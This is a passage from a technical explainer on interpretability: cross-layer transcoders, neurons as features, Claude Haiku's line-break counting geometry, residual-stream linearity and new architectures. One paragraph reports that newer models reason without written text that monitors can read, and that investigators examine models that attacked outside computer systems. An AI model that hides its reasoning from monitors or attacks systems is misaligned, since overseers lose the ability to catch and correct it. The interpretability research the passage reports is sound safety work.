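In February 2026 researchers used a Boolean toy model whose circuit they knew to show that cross-layer transcoders represented its multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits. Widely used sparsity penalties favoured this. They also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

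Ameisen and colleagues anticipated this danger and hoped to limit it by training on varied text and on every layer's output instead of just the final one. Training on every layer's output does not help in the example above, because the shortcut predicts both layers' outputs perfectly. Varied text helps only if it includes cases where one step occurs without the other. Interventions can still reveal the error, but only if researchers think to disturb the missing step.

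Per-layer transcoders can't make this mistake, but they leave more unexplained. On a prompt for which Ameisen and colleagues published both graphs, the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37 on a measure that is higher for more complete explanations from input to output. Other groups have worked with per-layer transcoders anyway. Anthropic released its tracing tools as an open library in May 2025, and Neuronpedia, a site that hosts attribution graphs, reports that the first release used per-layer transcoders for small Gemma and Llama models.

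### Back to neurons

Learned features also depend on choices made in training. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", expecting to find a feature that makes the model output that word. No feature was active on all twelve. Each covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders split the concept more finely. A model's own neurons don't have this problem, because their number is fixed. Their outputs also add up to exactly the MLP's output, so no error nodes are needed.

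In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues found that, after setting weak activations to zero, both kinds of transcoder beat neurons by a wide margin on every measure. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. They built a complete circuit-tracing method on neurons, using gradients to estimate each neuron's effect. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the first study compares neurons with transcoders and the second compares them with sparse autoencoders.

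In October 2026, Cammarata made the stronger claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread some of the original examples of neurons with mixed meanings. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find those examples. One famous circuit in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to show the model storing a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The model's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

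Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as neurons that came to detect related inputs over the course of training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its inputs look unrelated if we examine it only at the end of training.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations taken separately.) About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures are rough, since they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one rater could call a single topic and another several.

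*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests on another Qwen model, which routes each token to a few experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time, but the task was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description was harder, and reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

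A small percentage of neurons can still be a large number to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The Qwen model in the Goodfire study needed 320 neurons in each layer, while Haiku's transcoder used 235 features in total but had a much larger error.

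In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another critic, testingthewaters (2026), praises the work but compares it with the field's original motives, which included anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. Descriptions that fit a neuron on ordinary text may not cover what it does on strange prompts, where such behaviour is most likely to appear.

Anthropic's fellows programme then studied neurons as well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer three objections to using neurons for interpretability by looking at what a neuron writes as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron's output adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.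 In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

The second objection is that layers represent the same concept in different ways, as the failures of the logit lens had suggested. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, as they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so one can still see how the model recalls the fact.

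This weakens the case for superposition inside MLP layers, because much of that case rested on neurons' inputs. The argument for superposition in the residual stream is separate. Even if every neuron represented a single feature, the neurons would have to share a stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart, so a table of virtual weights between them would contain interference. Neurons may turn out to be better nodes for a circuit, but it would still be hard to tell real connections from accidental ones.

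### A change of priorities

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap use neurons for practical safety work that doesn't require a complete circuit. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models.

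Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, says the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives priority to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. The team also has to investigate real misbehaviour, including attacks on outside computer systems, and often needs to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

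This means the group that developed attribution graphs is investing less in the goal they were built for, a full account of a model in terms of its parts and connections. The graphs can still help explain a single incident if the crucial step appears among the active features. But an investigator who mainly needs to know whether a model recognised a test, or knew that a target was real, can often start by reading the residual stream, which is quicker than tracing every edge. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

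## What does a circuit across layers look like in a production model?

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most complete accounts of a circuit in a commercial model. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed width, such as source code, email archives and court rulings. The researchers began with an attribution graph and then looked for a simpler explanation in the geometry of the residual stream.

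A person can see when a line is nearly full, but Haiku receives only token numbers, which do not show how many characters each token contains. In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". That word needs 10 characters with a space and a full stop, but only 8 are left, so Haiku should break the line first. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

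Haiku therefore needs a running count of the characters in the current line, the width of earlier lines, and the length of the next word. In tests on ordinary prose rewrapped to widths between 15 and 150 characters, it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line at every width.

### A count that lies along a curve

To see how Haiku represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the stream in an early layer over all tokens with the same count, from 1 to 150. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages. Within this six-dimensional subspace, the averages lie in order along a winding curve, which looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues call such a curve a "feature manifold". It is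 one-dimensional because a single number, the count, fixes a position on it.

A curve that winds through six dimensions can store 150 counts as vectors that have similar lengths but point in different directions. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart for later layers to distinguish them, so the vector for 150 would be many times longer than the vector for 1. Layer normalisation would then remove much of that difference. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this problem but use 150 dimensions.

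A linear probe, a common test that predicts the count from a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, could easily have missed this. Its R² after the second layer was 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. A helix that advances steadily along its axis also passes this test, so the high score doesn't show that the count lies along a single direction.

Two interventions showed that Haiku uses the subspace. Removing its leading directions from one early layer had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline. The researchers also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt:

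new stream = stream − μ(old count) + μ(new count)

where μ is the average vector for a count. They did this at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

### Many heads, each with a rough guess

Attention heads in the first two layers build the count. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts it with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from both layers reach 0.97.

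Each first-layer head attends only to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually shifts its attention to recent tokens. The attention left on the newline roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains so far, and a token averages about four characters. Different heads make this shift at different points in the line.

Gurnee and colleagues describe one head that attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which it writes towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. After that, its default estimate is 40, which it lowers if the tokens it attends to are short and raises if they are long.

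The output of each first-layer head runs almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs add up. In a simplified example with two heads, head A responds to counts between 0 and 40, and head B to counts between 40 and 80:

| Count | Head A writes | Head B writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| 40 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 80 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

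Each head's output varies along one axis, but the sum of the outputs changes direction at a count of 40. Head A's output alone does not distinguish 40 from 80, and head B's alone does not distinguish 0 from 40. The second-layer heads take the first layer's estimate and the token lengths as input. Their outputs, which are already curved, make the count more precise.

In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, most classes of head had their own recognisable job. In the production model, no single head writes an accurate count, so listing each head's contribution would explain little without describing the shape those contributions form together. The evidence is also stronger for the heads' combined output than for what each head does, because the interventions tested the subspace, while the account of individual heads rests mainly on their weights, attention patterns and outputs.

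### Turning one curve against another

At each newline, Haiku also stores the width of the line that just ended, along a similar curve. It seems to compute the width in much the same way, with a partly different set of heads. "Boundary heads" then compare the two curves. Their queries read the count at the current token and their keys read the width at the newline, so they use both Q-composition and K-composition.

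A circle shows how this comparison can work. Suppose the count i lies at the angle iθ and the width w at the angle wθ. If a head's QK matrix rotates the count by an angle δ, its attention score is proportional to

cos((w − i)θ − δ)

The score is highest when w − i = δ/θ, so the head responds to a particular number of remaining characters, whatever the line width. If w and i were each represented along a straight line, a QK matrix could only multiply them, so the score would keep rising with the character count and would not peak near the end of the line.

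One circle gives a very broad peak. With θ = 2°, the score five characters away from the peak is still 98 per cent of the maximum. Adding a second circle that turns by 18° per character, and averaging the two scores, reduces this to 49 per cent. But 20 characters from the peak, the second circle has made a full turn, and the average rises back to 88 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues found a fainter rebound of this kind, which they call "ringing", in Haiku. They show that it arises when a sharply curved line has to fit into a few dimensions. The softmax keeps these secondary peaks from receiving much attention.

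The rotation's effect is clear in Haiku's weights. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After they pass through a boundary head's query and key matrices, the best-matching pairs have a similarity of almost 1, and the width in each pair is slightly larger than the count. A random head from the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

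A single boundary head produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so Haiku uses sets of about three, each with a different rotation and most informative over a different range. Each head's output is again almost one-dimensional, but their sum forms an evenly spaced curve that represents the number of characters remaining, and two directions capture 92 per cent of its variance. Removing this two-dimensional subspace mainly affected newline prediction, and substituting the representation of a different number of remaining characters changed whether Haiku predicted a newline.

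### Does the next word fit?

About 90 per cent of the way through the network, the stream contains both the number of characters remaining, r, and the length of the next token, n. Gurnee and colleagues found the two in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. If we treat them as straight lines along perpendicular unit vectors a and b, the stream contains

r a + n b

and its dot product with b − a is n − r. This is positive exactly when the word is too long, so one linear read is enough to make the decision. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round.) If both numbers lay along the same direction, the stream would contain only their sum, and no later layer could recover the difference.

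A flat boundary based on these averages separated newlines from other tokens in real text with an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a random newline case above a random other case 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku mispredicts the next word.

This stage is the least complete part of the explanation. Haiku often has several plausible next words of different lengths, and the researchers did not work out how it handles them. It might simply give the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit. The researchers tested this by removing the line breaks from a prompt, and the predictions differed too much for that to be the whole mechanism.

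### Fooling the counter

If the counting heads rely on finding the last newline, drawing their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of these heads also attend to "@@", a delimiter in git diffs, which show changes to code. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the newline reliably.

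The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most only moderately lowered the probability of a newline, which was originally 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly found in code or used as delimiters, and these also tended to divert the counting heads' attention the most. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers used it to find a failure that few people would have guessed from Haiku's behaviour.

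### Ten features or one curve

The same count can also be described by a family of learned features. Ten of the 10 million features in a crosscoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers) followed the count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. Usually two or three neighbouring features were active at once, and their relative strengths gave a position between them. Rebuilding the stream from these ten features reproduced the curve closely, but with slight kinks, like a bend approximated by a few straight segments.

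Features helped the researchers find the mechanism. They had first tried probing and patching without features, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For instance, they did not know that Haiku stores the line width only at newlines. Once they had found the mechanism, the curve made it easier to understand than the features did. Describing a boundary head with ten features each for count and width would take a table of a hundred interactions, whereas the geometric description needs one rotation. The paper calls the extra detail a "complexity tax".

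Crosscoders of three different sizes divided Haiku's curve in much the same way, so the ten features are not an accident of one training run. Other curves may be harder to recognise. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found that they typically spread a curve over many partly redundant features, which would look like unrelated detectors to someone inspecting them one at a time. Grouping features by whether they tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, recovered known structures for temperature and colour and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping them by the similarity of their directions did not work. Bhalla and colleagues caution that "manifold" is partly a hopeful term, since nobody has shown that these shapes meet the strict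 mathematical definition.

### Other models and other tasks

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in seven open models and found it in most of them. Three directions, rather than six, captured 94 to 98 per cent of the variance among the averages in every model except GPT-2. The count was easiest to read somewhat later, between layers 3 and 18. Size alone did not determine whether a model could do the task. GPT-2 XL predicted 20 per cent of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64 per cent, perhaps because its training data contained more wrapped text.

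These measurements show where the count can be read, but not whether the models use it. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing the three main directions at layer 5 sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random ones had little effect. They then fine-tuned the model to bring its representation of the count closer to a perfect helix, without training it on line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6.

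However, copying the improved helix back into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the fine-tuning must have helped mostly by changing something outside those three dimensions. This is compatible with the result in Haiku, where the researchers replaced one count with a quite different one. A model can rely on its count and still make most of its mistakes for other reasons, such as a poor estimate of the line width. Llama's errors were indeed largest when it had seen only a few earlier lines.

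*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) gives the best evidence that the mechanism is useful beyond line breaks. Dunefsky and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of an exact length and found three heads in one layer that track how much of the sentence is left. Position and target length lie on matching curves in these heads' queries and keys, as in Haiku's boundary heads. The model also uses target lengths that it has to infer. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of those strings with activations from shorter ones, the model usually ended a third string at about the shorter length.

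A search through ordinary text found signs of the same heads operating in tweets, DNA sequences, haikus and the cells of text tables. This evidence is weaker because the researchers picked interesting examples by hand and did not intervene on them.

Curves also matter for quantities other than character counts. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) changed Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of weekdays, months, letters and ages. When they moved the representation from Monday to Thursday along the curve, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes to unrelated words, because the line passes through states the model does not normally enter.

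All these examples involve values with a natural order, which researchers can label in advance. Gurnee and colleagues also chose line breaking because it is common in training data and Haiku does it well. They expect such tasks to have unusually clear mechanisms. Even in the "aluminum" prompt, the geometric account covers only the spacing, and the researchers relied on features alone for the steps that depend on meaning.

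## When is the decomposition exact, and when does it mislead?

After any run of an ordinary transformer, the final residual stream is, by construction, exactly the sum of what the components wrote to it. Predicting the effect of changing one term is harder, because later components compute their own terms from the stream.

The small example from earlier sections shows the difference. Suppose we add the vector (0, 0, 0, k) to the stream just after the two heads write to it. The vector stays in the stream to the end, so if nothing else changed, the logit for "mat" would rise by k. But the neuron's input is the first coordinate minus the fourth, so it falls from 2 to 2 − k, and the neuron writes less.

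| k | Neuron's input | Logit if nothing else changed | Actual logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | −2 | 8 | 7 |

Doubling the edit from 2 to 4 triples its effect on the logit, from 1 to 3, because the neuron is already off at 2.

### Linear in what?

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what the residual stream is supposed to be linear in. He is challenging researchers' frequent claim that the stream is linear and that this is why the logit lens works, or why adding a "steering vector" to the stream changes a model's behaviour predictably.

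The final residual stream is linear in the outputs of the layers, since it is their sum. But adding a vector v to the stream halfway through also changes the later layers' outputs, so the final stream does not change by just v or a simple function of v. The stream is also not linear in its own value one layer earlier, because the MLP and the normalisation are non-linear. Each layer starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix, but Hewitt argues that a function that begins with a linear step can still be as non-linear as any other.

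He then points out that a network with no residual connections is a sum as well. If it has four layers with outputs f₁ to f₄, its final state is

0 f₁ + 0 f₂ + 0 f₃ + 1 f₄

So if being a sum of layer outputs makes a transformer linear, every neural network is linear.

This is correct about the sum, but the two networks differ in what their later layers can read. Without residual connections, the fourth layer receives only f₃, and anything the first layer computed has to pass through the second and third. In a transformer, the fourth layer receives x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₃, so the first layer's output arrives unchanged. Elhage and colleagues, who describe the stream as having a "deeply linear structure", use this to define virtual weights between layers that are far apart. If a neuron has the read vector r, its input before the non-linear function is

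(r · c₀ + r · c₁ + … + r · cₙ) / s

where the c's are everything written so far and s is the normalisation divisor. For a neuron in GPT-2 small's last MLP layer, that makes 156 terms: one for the embedding, 144 for attention heads and 11 for earlier MLP layers. In the table above, the neuron's input falls by exactly k every time, even though the logit does not rise by k.

Hewitt anticipates part of this reply, namely that a layer ignores any direction its read matrix does not cover. He notes that this is an empty statement if the matrix covers every direction, as it can for a whole MLP layer. It is informative for smaller components, though. A head in GPT-2 small computes its values from at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so an edit confined to the other 704 cannot change what the head copies, except through normalisation. Hewitt's argument that writes are not linear uses a formula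 that normalises the MLP's output. GPT-2 instead normalises before the read, and an MLP layer writes a weighted sum of its neurons' write vectors, plus a constant.

The architecture therefore guarantees that a researcher can list exactly which components contributed to a given input. It does not guarantee that an edit will have a predictable effect on the output several layers later, or that the logit lens shows what the model is about to predict. Hewitt accepts that additive edits often work, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions on which they do. He thinks such methods should be judged by their experimental results. Those results are mixed, as one would expect without a guarantee. For example, the logit lens worked fairly well on GPT-2 and badly on BLOOM.

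### One number that depends on everything

Even the list of contributions to an input needs a qualification, because the divisor s is σ, the spread of the stream's coordinates, which depends on all the contributions together. The other steps of layer normalisation fold into the neighbouring weights because they are the same for every input. Subtracting the average, for instance, always removes the same direction. Elhage and colleagues note that batch normalisation, an older method that uses a fixed σ after training, would fold into the weights completely. They suggest training models with it, but batch normalisation performs worse in language models.

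Direct logit attribution freezes σ at its recorded value, so it misses the change in σ that removing a component would cause. This is why removing a share of 0.5 in the earlier example of self-repair lowered the logit by only 0.21.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages. On average, the share differed from the true direct effect by 49 per cent of the effect's size (confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent).

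The 49 per cent error is for the logit of the correct token alone. The error grows with the size of the quantity that researchers split into shares, and most circuit studies split the difference between two answers' logits, which is usually much smaller than a single logit. Their error is therefore probably lower, though the experiment does not show by how much.

### Taking normalisation out

Baroni and colleagues also removed the problem by replacing σ with a fixed average in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they changed one normalisation step at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. They also added a penalty for variation in σ between positions. The whole process took 300 to 800 training steps.

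As a control, they trained copies for the same number of steps with normalisation left in place. The table gives the loss on the Pile, a large, varied text dataset, excluding passages with tokens absent from the fine-tuning data.

| GPT-2 | Original | Control | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
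| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The loss was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than in the originals, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by roughly 2.5 to 9 per cent. Longer training did not close the gap to the control, so normalisation seems to give a small but lasting benefit.

Filtering the Pile matters for GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered data, the version without normalisation had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model. The median loss hardly changed, so the version without normalisation must have assigned extremely low probabilities to the correct tokens in a few unusual sequences.

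With σ fixed, direct logit attribution has exactly zero error because the stream maps linearly to the logits. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and researchers had blamed normalisation for some of its errors. Rescaling the whole stream has no effect after normalisation, so the gradient in that direction is zero even if a large patch would matter. But on 480 indirect-object prompts, attribution patching was no more accurate in the model without normalisation, so its errors must come mostly from other non-linear steps, such as the softmax in attention or the MLPs.

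Removing normalisation also disabled some neurons. GPT-2 medium's last MLP layer contains "confidence neurons", which have large write vectors but change all logits by about the same amount. Their direct effect on the probabilities is close to zero, so attribution makes them look unimportant. They change the model's confidence through the normalisation divisor. For example, if the two leading logits are 6 and 3, the first token is about 20 times as likely as the second. If a confidence neuron makes the stream 1.5 times as long without favouring either token, normalisation shrinks the logits to 4 and 2, and the ratio falls to about 7. Ablating the three main confidence neurons raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without normalisation, which was also more confident overall.

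A model without normalisation is therefore an imperfect stand-in for the original. In the original GPT-2 medium, the stream at the first token grows to several times its usual length, and many heads attend to that token when little in the text is relevant to their function. Without normalisation, the growth disappears, and the share of heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention falls from 55 to 45 per cent. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in using these models to study the originals. They have tested the method only on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. However, the fine-tuning the method needs grows more slowly than model size.

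### Normalised outputs

Some designs change the update rule itself. The mildest change normalises what a layer writes:

x′ = x + Norm(F(x))

Google's Gemma 2, for example, normalises both the input and the output of each layer. The layers' contributions still add up, but the heads in a layer share the output normalisation's divisor, so if one head writes a longer vector, it shrinks the contributions of the others. Hewitt's objection to linear writes does apply here. Splitting the layer's output among its heads requires freezing the output normalisation's σ as well.

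Other designs normalise the stream itself. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists the rules for several of them. In DeepNorm, the rule is

x′ = Norm(α x + F(x))

where α is a fixed number. KEEL is similar but also normalises the input to F. The original transformer of 2017 used the same rule as DeepNorm with α = 1.

With every σ frozen, the stream is still a weighted sum, but each layer rescales everything that earlier layers wrote. A large write in layer 20 therefore shrinks layer 3's contribution, even if no component removes what layer 3 wrote. The Kimi Team describes normalising only the inputs as the dominant practice, so this complication affects few current language models.

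### Several streams

Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, keep several parallel streams. DeepSeek's constrained version uses the same update rule, which appeared in an earlier section:

new X = B X + C F(A X)

The matrix B mixes whole streams and never mixes the coordinates within a stream. So if a component in layer i writes the vector c, layer l receives the same vector multiplied by a single number:

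k = Aₗ Bₗ₋₁ … Bᵢ₊₁ Cᵢ

In an ordinary transformer, k is always 1. Suppose instead that a model has two streams, that c enters only the first, and that each B keeps 80 per cent of a stream in place and moves 20 per cent to the other. Two layers later, the first stream contains 0.68c and the second 0.32c, so how much of c a layer receives depends on which stream it reads.

Contributions therefore still add once a researcher has recorded A, B and C for each token, much as they do with frozen attention patterns. The virtual weights between two components keep their pattern and change only in size. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that its A and C, like B, contain no negative numbers, which prevents signals from cancelling. This means k can't be negative, so a vector that raises a later neuron's input on one prompt will not lower it on another. The original hyper-connections did not guarantee this because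 they allowed negative coefficients.

Prediction becomes harder because A, B and C depend on the contents of the streams, so ablating a component changes how the model routes everything written before and after it. Engineers are unlikely to give up the mixing, since most of the improvement comes from it. When Xie and colleagues added the three parts of the original hyper-connections one at a time, B alone lowered the loss by 0.022, out of a total of 0.027. The constrained version with four streams adds 6.7 per cent to training time. DeepSeek uses it in V4-Pro and V4-Flash, and has kept the four streams in V4.1-Flash.

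### Choosing among earlier layers

Attention residuals address a side effect of the plain sum. As the stream grows with depth, each new layer has to write longer vectors to have any influence. In the Kimi Team's design, a layer instead takes a weighted average of all earlier outputs:

input to layer l = α₀ v₀ + α₁ v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁ vₗ₋₁

Here v₀ is the embedding and the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights come from a softmax over the scores wₗ · Norm(vᵢ), where wₗ is a learned vector for each layer. They are positive, add up to 1, and vary from token to token.

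A researcher who has recorded the mixing weights can still split a layer's input exactly into contributions from earlier layers. But the layers no longer share a single stream. Layers 10 and 11 each read their own mixture, so a logit lens applied at layer 10 would decode a vector that layer 11 never receives.

Ablation also becomes ambiguous. Suppose a layer reads two earlier outputs with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the second has a score of 0. Replacing the first output with zeros gives it a score of 0 as well, so both weights become 0.5 and the second output's contribution doubles. Removing the first output from the list gives the second a weight of 1, so its contribution quadruples. In a plain residual stream, the two operations are identical and leave the second output's contribution unchanged.

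The design could make some questions easier to answer because its weights show which layers read from which. In a 16-block test model, each layer put most weight on the output just before it, but the embedding received some weight throughout, and a few layers put weight on much earlier outputs. A high weight doesn't prove that a layer uses an output, because the layer's own matrices may still filter it out.

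Large models use a "block" version that uses fewer resources. It adds layer outputs as usual within each block, then uses the softmax to weight the block totals. All the components in a finished block therefore share one weight, and the plain decomposition still applies among them. In the Kimi Team's tests, this version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. It added less than 4 per cent to training time and less than 2 per cent to running time.

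The method can also help when its weights are fixed rather than dependent on the text. In one of the team's smaller models, attention residuals lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.737, and a variant with fixed weights lowered it to 1.749, more than half of the improvement. But DenseFormer, an earlier design with fixed weights, did not lower the loss in the same comparison. Fixed weights would be much more convenient for interpretability, because virtual weights would again be the same for every prompt, apart from normalisation.

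Moonshot uses attention residuals in its largest model. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* uses the block version of attention residuals, with four attention layers and four expert layers in each block.

### A stream built for interpretation

Those designs aim for better performance. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, accept worse performance in exchange for a stream that is easier to interpret. They split it into a token stream t, which only attention layers update, and a context stream e, which only MLP layers update:

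new t = t + Attn(t + e, t)

new e = e + MLP(t + e)

Attention heads compute their queries and keys from both streams but their values from the token stream, t, alone, so MLP layers can influence where a head attends but not what it copies. If the attention patterns and normalisation divisors are frozen, the token stream is an exactly linear function of the input tokens, however many layers the model has. Path expansion stops at the first MLP layer in an ordinary transformer, but here it would work through every layer of the token stream.

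A stricter variant leaves t fixed at the token embeddings and sends the attention output to e. Heads can then copy only information about the original tokens, which rules out V-composition. The stricter variant's loss was 2.66, compared with 2.67 for the standard version.

Kerce and Fox also limit how heads share information. In the version they recommend, one number for each pair of heads controls how much passes between them. They report that this raises the loss by 2.5 per cent, and that separating the heads completely, including in the MLP layers, raises it by about 8 per cent. The baseline for these figures already has two streams, so they exclude the effect of splitting the stream, which raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67 in a separate comparison.

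Together, the two increases raise the loss of the recommended version by about 0.15 nats, which would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 14 per cent. This total is rough because the two comparisons used different vocabularies and amounts of training. It is still larger than the increase Baroni and colleagues found on the filtered text when they removed normalisation from any GPT-2 model. The models in the two comparisons had fewer than 30 million parameters and learned from school teaching materials, so the increase for a large general-purpose model could be quite different.

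## Why does the method suit transformers better than recurrent networks?

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time, and at each token it updates its recurrent state, a set of numbers that serves as its memory. Most neural language models before transformers worked this way, and some recent ones do too. Like the residual stream, the recurrent state carries information from earlier steps to later ones. Whether a researcher can split the state into contributions depends on how the network updates it.

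### Three update rules

The classic recurrent network updates its state h with

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the input at token t, the other letters are learned weights, and tanh squeezes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The whole state passes through the same W and the same tanh at every token, so nothing an early token contributed stays as it was.

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, W and V are 1, b is 0, and the network receives two inputs of 1. The state becomes 0.762 and then 0.943. Setting the first input to zero lowers the final state by 0.181, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.301, for a total of 0.482. The first input alone would give a final state of 0.642, and the second alone would give 0.762, for a total of 1.404. Neither total equals 0.943, and there is no unique way to divide the final state between the two inputs.

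The non-linear function causes this problem, and a recurrent network can do without one. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a network that reads text character by character and has a separate matrix and vector for each character:

hₜ = W₍ₓₜ₎ hₜ₋₁ + b₍ₓₜ₎

Each character adds its vector b, which the matrices of all later characters then transform, so its contribution to any later logit can be computed exactly. After "annual reve", the network correctly predicts "n", for "revenue". The contributions from "reve" alone favour "r", as in "reverse", but adding those from "annual" makes "n" the top prediction.

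This network, with about 1.3 million parameters, predicted Wikipedia text as well as an LSTM of the same size. On a larger and more varied dataset, it needed 1.36 bits per character, compared with 1.1 for the best LSTM. The design also scales badly with vocabulary size. At the width that Foerster and colleagues analysed, the matrices alone would require over two billion parameters for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

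An LSTM comes closer to the residual stream, because it adds new content to a memory called the cell state:

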